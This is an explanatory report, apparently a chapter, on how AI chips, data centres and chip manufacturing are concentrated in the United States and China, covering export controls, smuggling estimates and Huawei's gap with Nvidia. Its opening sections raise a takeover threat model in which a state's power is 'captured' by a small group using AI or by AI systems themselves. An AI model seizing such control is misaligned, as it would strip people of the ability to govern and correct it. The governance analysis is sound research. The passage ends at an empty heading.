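# The concentration of AI-relevant industrial and computing capacity in the United States and China, and what it means for control of advanced AI

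## Why physical capacity matters for controlling AI

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power and large shares of its electricity, manufacturing, food production and military strength. This concentration matters for controlling advanced AI because the software depends on chips, buildings and power stations that somebody has to own, supply and guard. If two countries hold nearly all of these, their governments might be able to decide what happens with advanced AI, and a group that took over those governments might be very hard to stop.

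*Control* here means the ability to decide whether, how and for whom anyone builds and uses advanced AI, and to enforce that decision. A government that bans a model but cannot find the computers running it lacks control. *Capture* means that a state loses the power to make its own decisions, either to a small group using AI or to AI systems themselves.

### How developers build and run a frontier model

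A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its makers need data, algorithms (the design of the model and the methods for training it), skilled people, and *compute*, which is the computing power that specialised chips supply to train and run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into design, training, enhancement and deployment.

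During design, researchers choose the size and structure of a neural network, a very large mesh of adjustable numbers called weights, and the data it will learn from. Much of this is trial and error, which also requires chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

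Training means passing huge amounts of text and other data through the network, comparing its predictions with what came next, and adjusting the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts a frontier training run at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). Fast cables must connect the chips so that they work as one machine.

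Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that each of these chips packages a processor with stacks of *high-bandwidth memory*, which feed it data. Without that memory, the processor sits idle. The finished chips go into servers, and the servers go into a data centre, a building whose main physical function is to supply electricity and remove heat. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. That was a big cluster in 2023. Epoch AI estimates, as reported by TechSpot, that Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, draws roughly 691 megawatts and has cost $18 billion to build.

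After the main training run, developers improve the model with further rounds of practice and human feedback. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, this stage took far less compute than the main run. Developers then deploy the model and run it on new inputs, which is called *inference*. Each answer takes little compute, but a popular product has to produce a great many. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which serves around a billion people, split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025.

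Chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit equals one Nvidia H100. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million units at the end of 2025. The world's stock had passed 15 million by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The stock has grown quickly since, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months by Epoch AI's count.

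A government can stop a dangerous model fairly easily before it is trained, but only with great difficulty afterwards. Training a frontier model takes a vast cluster, while a single copy of the trained model can run on a few GPUs. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett also calls verifiable deletion of a trained model an unsolved problem, because ordinary training scatters copies across many chips and no developer can prove to a rival state that the last copy is gone.

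### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is well suited to governing AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain.

Large clusters are *detectable* because of their size, heat and power consumption. Epoch AI finds them using land-use maps, gas turbine permits and satellite images of cooling equipment. An intelligence agency could presumably do better. Sastry and colleagues concede that detectability has limits. A determined state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

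Compute is *excludable*: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip busy with one job is also unavailable for another. Ideas are harder to restrict, because once a method is in print, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Compute is *quantifiable* because chips have known speeds and inspectors can count them, so lawmakers can write numerical thresholds into rules. For example, the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act are based on the total compute used to train a model, as *Beyond Training* (2026) describes.

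The last property is the *concentrated supply chain*. Some steps in making advanced chips are *chokepoints*, meaning they have so few suppliers that one supplier can halt the whole process. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients, and the trained model itself, against the same properties:

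| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the judgments of nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about that connection healthy. They also warn that the levers that could support safety could equally entrench an authoritarian regime. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls on AI, which mainly target China, partly to the idea of compute governance. If that is right, the idea has helped to sour relations between the two governments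 that would have to put it into practice.

### Where chips stand, who owns them, who uses them

Claims about a country's share of AI compute often conflate where the compute is located, who owns it and who uses it, but each of these gives a different government a different kind of power.

A data centre's location gives the host state territorial jurisdiction over it. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes this as the most enforceable kind of jurisdiction, and one that small states have as well as large ones. Officials can enter the building, demand an audit before a training run starts, or cut the power. The data centre's owner is also subject to the law of its home country. The US Cloud Act of 2018, for example, lets American law enforcement obtain warrants for data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. The company that uses the hardware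 to train a model ends up with the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they train on and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

When a Chinese developer rents American-owned chips in a Malaysian data centre, three governments have some control. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally permit Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, with some restrictions. Malaysia can shut the data centre, the US government can order the owner to end the contract, and the Chinese government can tell the developer what to do with the finished model. Once the model's weights have been copied to China, Malaysia and the United States have little leverage left. A table of chip locations would list this capacity under Malaysia and a table of owners would list it under the United States, so neither would show China's control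 over the model.

Estimates of each country's share of AI compute depend on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Neither figure for China includes the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

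### What matters once AI is powerful

Who can build advanced AI depends on access to chips and electricity. Supplying an army and manufacturing goods require other kinds of capacity, and a country could lead in one kind and lag in another.

According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects that once AI inside data centres matches people in all areas, physical embodiment and infrastructure will limit its influence on the world. On this view, robots and the factories that make them become the bottleneck. An *industrial explosion* is a period in which AI and robots build more factories and robots, so output grows faster and faster.

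Estimates of how fast AI could expand industry differ widely. The researcher Carl Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that a robotic industry could double in a matter of months if all labour costs were removed, production scaled up massively, and costs fell as they have for past technologies. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls economic growth in the tens of percent a year plausible, with robot factories allowing the leader to build more weapons than its rivals. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in a little over two and a half years, while an industry that doubles every six months quadruples in a year. Nobody has observed either case, but the slower one would give other countries time to notice and respond, while in the faster one a modest head start in factories could be decisive.

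Physical capacity includes food and armed force as well as factories. Neither food nor armed force helps train a model, but both affect whether a state can make its decisions about AI hold. A state that orders a data centre to close may have to enforce the order, survive a blockade imposed in response, or fight off someone who ignores it. Anyone resisting a captured state would also need food and armed force.

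### The argument in premises

1. Building advanced AI, and running it at scale, takes physical capacity too large to hide or improvise.
2. The United States and China hold most of that capacity.
3. So their two governments, if they agreed, could control advanced AI.
4. The same two states hold most of the factories, food and armed force that resistance to a seizure of power would need, so whoever captured both would face little that could stop them.

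The premise that advanced AI requires large computing capacity is the one most likely to weaken over time. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, and the estimates Barnett cites range from 3 to 60 times less each year. That range is wide enough to make policy hard to plan. A job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years at the low end, and fewer than 30 in two years at the high end. Heim and colleagues argue that efficiency gains help everyone, so the most capable models should still come from the few developers with the largest clusters. Watching large clusters therefore remains useful if the danger lies in one developer being ahead of everyone else, but it becomes less useful if the danger lies in crossing a fixed level of capability, because reaching that level takes fewer chips each year.

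Models can also become more capable by running for longer, through extended reasoning or repeated attempts, and *Beyond Training* points out that rules about training compute miss this. This seems to me a bigger problem for those rules than for the idea that physical capacity matters, since heavy inference also needs many chips.

The United States and China may hold most of the chips in data centres but not most of what those chips depend on, such as the machines that make them. Even a very large share may not be enough for control. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a US–China agreement proposed by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. If the total is 15 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1% is 150,000, more than Barnett's upper figure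 for a frontier training run. Those chips are hard to use together when scattered in small clusters, but companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods of *distributed training*, which spreads one run over many sites. Kokotajlo and his co-authors respond that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, but that helps only if being ahead is what matters.

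Possessing AI-relevant capacity does not by itself enable the United States and China to control advanced AI jointly. Barnett thinks a regime built around a US–China agreement is plausible, because the two countries are both the main developers of AI and the dominant powers, and each could bring in its allies. Each government would have to be able to direct the companies that own and use the chips, and to let the other verify its compliance. Military data centres are the obvious obstacle to verification, but refusal is not inevitable, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. A war between the two countries would probably end the prospect of joint control, as would the release of a dangerous model small enough to run on unmonitored chips.

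The claim about capture fails if other countries have the means to resist, such as control of a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, or nuclear weapons and a secure food supply. It also fails if soldiers, engineers and power-station crews refuse to cooperate, so that taking over a government does not bring control of the country's physical capacity. Their refusal protects against capture only as long as their work cannot be done without them.

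## How much AI computing power each country has

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes for itself. Other published estimates of China's share range from 5% to 39%, mostly because the analysts counted different things.

### Chips by location and by owner

The October estimate relies on customs records. Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so a chip has to cross a border to reach almost any data centre, and customs officials record the shipment. Epoch AI adds a separate estimate for the chips that Chinese companies produce at home.

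The United States is extending its lead, having taken 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, so its average AI chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. China depends more on weaker chips partly because of American export controls.

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each vendor has sold, largely from the vendor's revenue, and then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, capital spending and industry research. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, it runs the calculation repeatedly with different plausible values and reports the median.

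This method produced the estimate of just over 5% for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. "China" here covers chips that Epoch AI infers were sold to companies based in mainland China, such as Huawei's Ascend chips and the chips Nvidia designed to comply with export rules. The Chinese government does not necessarily own them.

Smuggling explains much of the difference between the ownership estimate of 5% and the customs figure of 10%, since the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025, plus a median estimate of 660,000 from smuggling, for a total of about 1.9 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales by then at roughly 20 million, of which perhaps 16 million were running,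 because installation takes months. China's share of the chips sold would then be about 9%, close to the customs figure. This agreement is meaningful only if the customs data captured many of the smuggled chips on their way into China. The ownership and customs estimates also cover different dates, and the ownership data left out Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer that Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data now includes.

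An Epoch AI survey that still circulates found in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the survey, estimates that its list of clusters, compiled from public reports, covered only 10–20% of world capacity, but describes the split between countries as still broadly representative. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure. The survey is also out of date, because the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025.

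### Why Chinese estimates are higher

Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in September 2026 that the United States had 46% of global computing capacity and China 21%. He expected China to reach 30% by 2030 (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Older figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy, put China at 39% and the United States at 31%.

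If all of these numbers describe AI chips, neither pair is compatible with Epoch AI's. A 21% share at the end of 2025 would have meant that China had over 4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the total from Epoch AI's figures, which includes smuggled chips. China would have had to hide more than 2 million H100-equivalents from customs officials, chip vendors and industry analysts.

A likelier explanation is that Wu was counting more than AI chips. Li does not define "global computing capacity", but Chinese officials at the same conference treated "intelligent computing" as one part of a larger total, alongside storage and network capacity. China has many ordinary servers, which run websites, banks and government offices. Including them would shrink the American lead without making China any better at training AI models. Counting chips instead of computing power also raises China's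 share, nearly doubling it even in Epoch AI's data.

| Estimate | Date | Quantity counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs records | October 2026 | AI compute delivered since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% |
| Epoch AI, ownership | End of 2025 | AI compute, by owner | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, cluster survey | May 2025 | Known AI clusters, by location | About 75% | 15% |
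| Wu, reported by Li | September 2026 | "Global computing capacity" | 46% | 21% |
| CAICT | Earlier | Computing capacity, on CAICT's own measure | 31% | 39% |

China's AI computing capacity has recently grown at roughly the same pace as the world's, which does not point to a sharp rise in its share. An official from CAICT reported that the country's intelligent computing grew 177%, or about 2.8-fold, in the year to June 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the world's AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year. China would have to grow considerably faster than it has to gain nine percentage points of share by 2030.

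### Smuggled chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Each restriction gave Chinese buyers more reason to buy smuggled chips.

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China, one based on chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain outside the country and the other on chips sold or passed on to users inside it. The two estimates should be about the same, since every smuggled chip goes through both steps.

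Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI built a database of alleged diversions of AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. Two cases dominate it. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The alleged diversions in the database total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

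Juniewicz then lowered that total because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. She also raised it because journalists and prosecutors presumably miss a lot. Nobody knows how much they miss, so she assumed they detect about a quarter of the trade, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

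The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so the sellers advertise. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock the chips. Following an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Juniewicz assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. She allowed for larger sellers during the months in 2025 when the H20 was banned, and added a margin for buyers who arrange their own imports. Her median estimate was about 700,000.

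Combining the two, with more weight on the first, produced the estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total AI compute. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half.

The combined range is narrower than either of the two ranges behind it. It is probably too narrow, because several of the same smugglers appear in both sets of evidence and both sets depend on what a few reporters found. Agreement with other studies is only mildly reassuring, because their sources overlap too. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but he started from the CNAS study, which Juniewicz also used for her count of sellers.

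Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Such mismatches can be innocent. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, so their records differ for a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia. The trade category also includes ordinary servers.

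Nanos and colleagues, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, consider prices better evidence. Servers arriving in China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is the price of an AI server and far more than an ordinary one costs. They find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026 and conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of data centres held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5 gigawatts of similar equipment would be about 1.3 million. This is twice Epoch AI's median, but it covers most of an additional year, in which the trade seems to have grown.

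Smuggling therefore matters a great deal to China but has much less effect on the global balance. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, China would have had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with around 5 million owned by Google alone.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries, and none of the estimates above counts this compute as China's. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several such arrangements. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200 chips, or roughly 37,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers already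 have five- to seven-year contracts for much of that region's new capacity.

These deals were legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, and would have been legal even if the data centres had been in the United States. He suspects that Chinese companies preferred other countries because American intelligence agencies can more easily watch what happens on American soil.

On November 19, 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips to China (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is low, roughly 760 H100s,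 and linked data centres count together. INF Tech's cluster would exceed it several times over. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future chips.

The rule already seems to be having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

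No published count of rented chips is as detailed as the one for smuggled chips, but *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives a sense of the scale. It projects that in 2027 the United States will have about 6 times as much installed compute as Chinese companies can use from all sources. The ratio would rise to 12 to 1 if the US government blocked remote access and smuggling and also withdrew the licences it has granted for Nvidia's H200 chip. If the American total is the same in both cases, then without these restrictions, remote access, smuggling and licensed H200s would supply about half of the compute available to Chinese companies in 2027.

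Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 vary much more widely. With strict enforcement, the ratio would be 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent openly from American cloud providers, the ratio would fall to between 5 to 1 and 3 to 1.

### Who owns and uses the American share

Most American AI compute belongs to a handful of *hyperscalers*, companies that own very large numbers of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, most of it in chips of its own design. Meta had about a tenth, more than all companies in China combined, excluding smuggled chips.

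This 71% is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence. The hyperscalers keep some of their chips in other countries, while the American total includes chips owned by smaller cloud companies and by the AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX. Ownership can also be more complicated than the percentages suggest, since outside investors partly own some of the data centres and lenders hold others as collateral.

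Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the five best-equipped developers of frontier models together used less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10–15%, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20–30%. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15% between them. Epoch AI based the OpenAI figure on the company's disclosure of its data centre power, which it converted into a number of chips using the known power draw of Nvidia's hardware. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work, and those for Google and Meta are little better than guesses, because neither company publishes how it divides its chips between AI research and other uses.

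Many of the remaining AI chips are used to choose advertisements and posts for people's feeds. Others run less advanced language models, generate images and video, or are used in biology and robotics. A government that wanted to slow frontier research could therefore leave most of the world's AI chips alone for now, provided it could stop their owners from switching them to that research.

The leading developers' share is probably rising. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with a combined 20% of the world's compute kept growing that much faster than the total, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. Limits on chip production would slow them well before they reached 80%, but they are still buying and renting compute quickly. Anthropic, for example,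 has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the five largest American AI developers would have about ten times as much compute as the five largest Chinese ones at the end of 2026, compared with a national ratio of about 8 to 1. If the institute calculated both ratios in the same way, the top American developers would control a somewhat larger share of their country's compute than the top Chinese developers would of theirs.

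### Which figure answers which question

Location is the right measure of compute for inspecting data centres or shutting them down. The United States and China together host about 82% of the AI compute delivered since 2022. The other 18% includes many of the chips that Chinese companies rent, and the countries hosting it would have to cooperate with any inspection or shutdown there.

Ownership matters more if a government intends to act through companies. The US government could affect 71% of the world's AI compute by giving orders to only five companies. The 5% figure for Chinese companies is less useful to China's rivals than it looks because it omits smuggled chips, which Chinese owners have the most reason to hide.

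The relevant measure for judging who is likely to build the most capable model next year is how much computing power each country's developers use, including chips that Chinese developers smuggle or rent. The ratios from the Institute for Progress and Rhodium Group come closest to measuring this, but they are projections. Rhodium Group's could double or halve depending on how strictly the United States enforces a rule that is less than a month old.

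Whether a country can build a dangerous model at all depends on the absolute amount of compute it can bring together, so shares of any kind are a poor guide. China's legal stock of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents was twelve times the 100,000 chips that Barnett gives as the upper figure for a frontier training run. Those chips belong to many companies and are spread over many sites, but if the government gathered a tenth of them in one place, it would have enough for such a run.

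## Who can make the chips

Because the world's AI computing capacity more than doubles each year, over half of it is less than a year old. A country that lost access to new chips would fall behind quickly, even if it kept every chip it owned. The United States and China both run that risk, because neither can make a leading AI chip alone. American companies design the best chips but rely on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to make them. China can attempt almost every step itself, but with much weaker results.

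### From design to finished package

Nvidia's Blackwell chip starts with American engineers, who design the arrangement of its billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. American companies also lead in chip-design software, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*. Nvidia has strong American competitors. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate.

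Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its chip designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them onto wafers, thin discs of silicon that come mostly from Japan. A lithography machine uses light to project the pattern onto the wafer, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML builds EUV machines, and the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, calls the company Europe's most strategically significant chip asset. Between rounds of printing, other machines deposit, etch, polish and inspect layers of material. Many of these machines come from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, or from Tokyo Electron and DISCO in Japan.

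Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors at 62%, while the Observer Research Foundation gives more than 90% for "leading-edge" chips. They probably define "advanced" differently. The higher figure is the better guide for AI, since TSMC makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron, an American company. They make it by stacking memory chips. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory side by side on an *interposer*, a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. A Blackwell package contains two large pieces of processor silicon, called dies, and eight stacks of memory. Packaging used to be a routine step, but it now limits how powerful a chip can be. Lithography machines cannot print a die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers add computing power by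 fitting more dies into each package.

| Step | For a leading American chip | China's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | None, and probably none before 2030 |
| Other tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (United States); Tokyo Electron, DISCO (Japan) | Naura, Hwatsing |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, at about half the transistor density |
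| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | CXMT, XMC, about two generations behind |
| Packaging | TSMC (mostly Taiwan) | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

The United States and China are much less dominant in making chips than in owning them. The United States has the designs, much of the machinery and one of the three main memory companies, but it depends on allies for the rest. China has a company at nearly every step of production but no EUV machines, and its chipmakers still buy many foreign tools. If the two governments wanted to stop advanced chips from being made, most of the factories they would have to close are in Taiwan and South Korea.

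American chipmakers also depend on China for more than 5% of their equipment and materials, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026). The share is small, but one missing chemical can stop a production line if no other supplier has passed the factory's tests. China's controls on rare earths add to this problem. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls self-sufficiency unrealistic for the American industry and recommends mineral reserves and backup suppliers that chipmakers have tested in advance. The United States also relies partly on China for the circuit boards that hold finished chips, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025).

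### New factories in the United States

The US government has tried to move chip fabrication to the United States with about $50 billion of subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022 and, more recently, with threats of tariffs. The most important result for AI is TSMC's site in Arizona. *Geopolitics & The Chip Wars*, an anonymous online guide updated in June 2026, projects that the site's output will rise 80% this year and gives 2028 as the target for making 2-nanometre chips there. TSMC started mass production of those chips in Taiwan in late 2025, so Arizona would be two or three years behind. The projected rise is also from a small base, and it gives little indication of how many AI chips the site makes.

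The higher cost of manufacturing in the US is a smaller obstacle for AI chips than for most others. According to a post on SemiWiki, an industry forum, making chips in the US often costs over 25% more than in Taiwan. That would make a cheap chip unprofitable, but Nvidia's customers pay around $40,000 for a B300, its strongest Blackwell model.

Dependence on Taiwan is harder to avoid for packaging, because nearly all of it is still done there. A processor made in Arizona will usually have to be shipped to Taiwan before it can be used. Until packaging plants of similar quality open nearby, making chips in Arizona gives the United States only limited protection against losing TSMC's Taiwanese factories.

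### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shows how much China can do with its own supply chain. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, which Venkat Somala last updated in September 2026, compares what Huawei and Nvidia produce.

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million, or 3.9 times as many. The average Nvidia chip will also be 6.6 times as powerful. Huawei's chips add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, about 26 times as much computing power, which Epoch AI rounds to 25. Huawei's total computing power is a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei. Broadcom ships more than twice as much computing power in a quarter as Huawei does in a year.

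The gap per chip comes largely from fabrication. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, has no EUV machines, so it uses older lithography and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and causes more faults. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

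Defects also limit the size of each die. They scatter fairly evenly across a wafer, so a large die is much more likely to contain one. If 70% of dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, only about 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres will. Huawei seems to have responded by shrinking its dies. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. TSMC reportedly made many of the dies used in the 910C. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each.

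A chip's performance also depends on its memory and software, which H100-equivalents leave out. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei compares better on work that depends on moving data quickly, such as producing a chatbot's answers word by word. Nvidia's B300 moves 8 terabytes a second and the best version of the Ascend 950 moves 4. If the Ascend costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, buyers get the same data speed per dollar from either.

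### Why memory limits Huawei

Huawei could sell many more chips than it can make, and its main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of that stockpile this year.

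Huawei's mix of chips for 2026 reflects its limited access to fast memory. About 430,000 are older 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled Korean memory. Another 750,000 are a version of the Ascend 950 with slower, cheaper memory. This version is suited to reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but less suited to writing the answer, which requires fetching the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Only about 320,000 are the faster version with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese companies make the HBM for 240,000 of those.

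Epoch AI then asks how much Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It estimates how many wafers CXMT and its smaller competitor XMC will devote to HBM, subtracts the faulty output and the share that goes to other Chinese designers, and works out how many chips the rest could supply. The gap with Nvidia is the gap in usable memory multiplied by the gap in how much computing power each company pairs with a gigabyte of it:

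| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The 2026 total is 200 rather than 25 because it leaves out foreign memory and the chips that do not use HBM.

By 2028 memory will be a much smaller part of China's problem. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But Nvidia's chips will pull further ahead, because TSMC keeps improving its process while SMIC stays at roughly today's density. Nvidia also plans to stack layers of processor silicon vertically in 2028, and Huawei's AI chips will not do this until 2030. Each added gigabyte of memory will therefore give China less computing power relative to Nvidia. Huawei would still make only about 1 million H100-equivalents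 a year in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

### What could overturn the forecast

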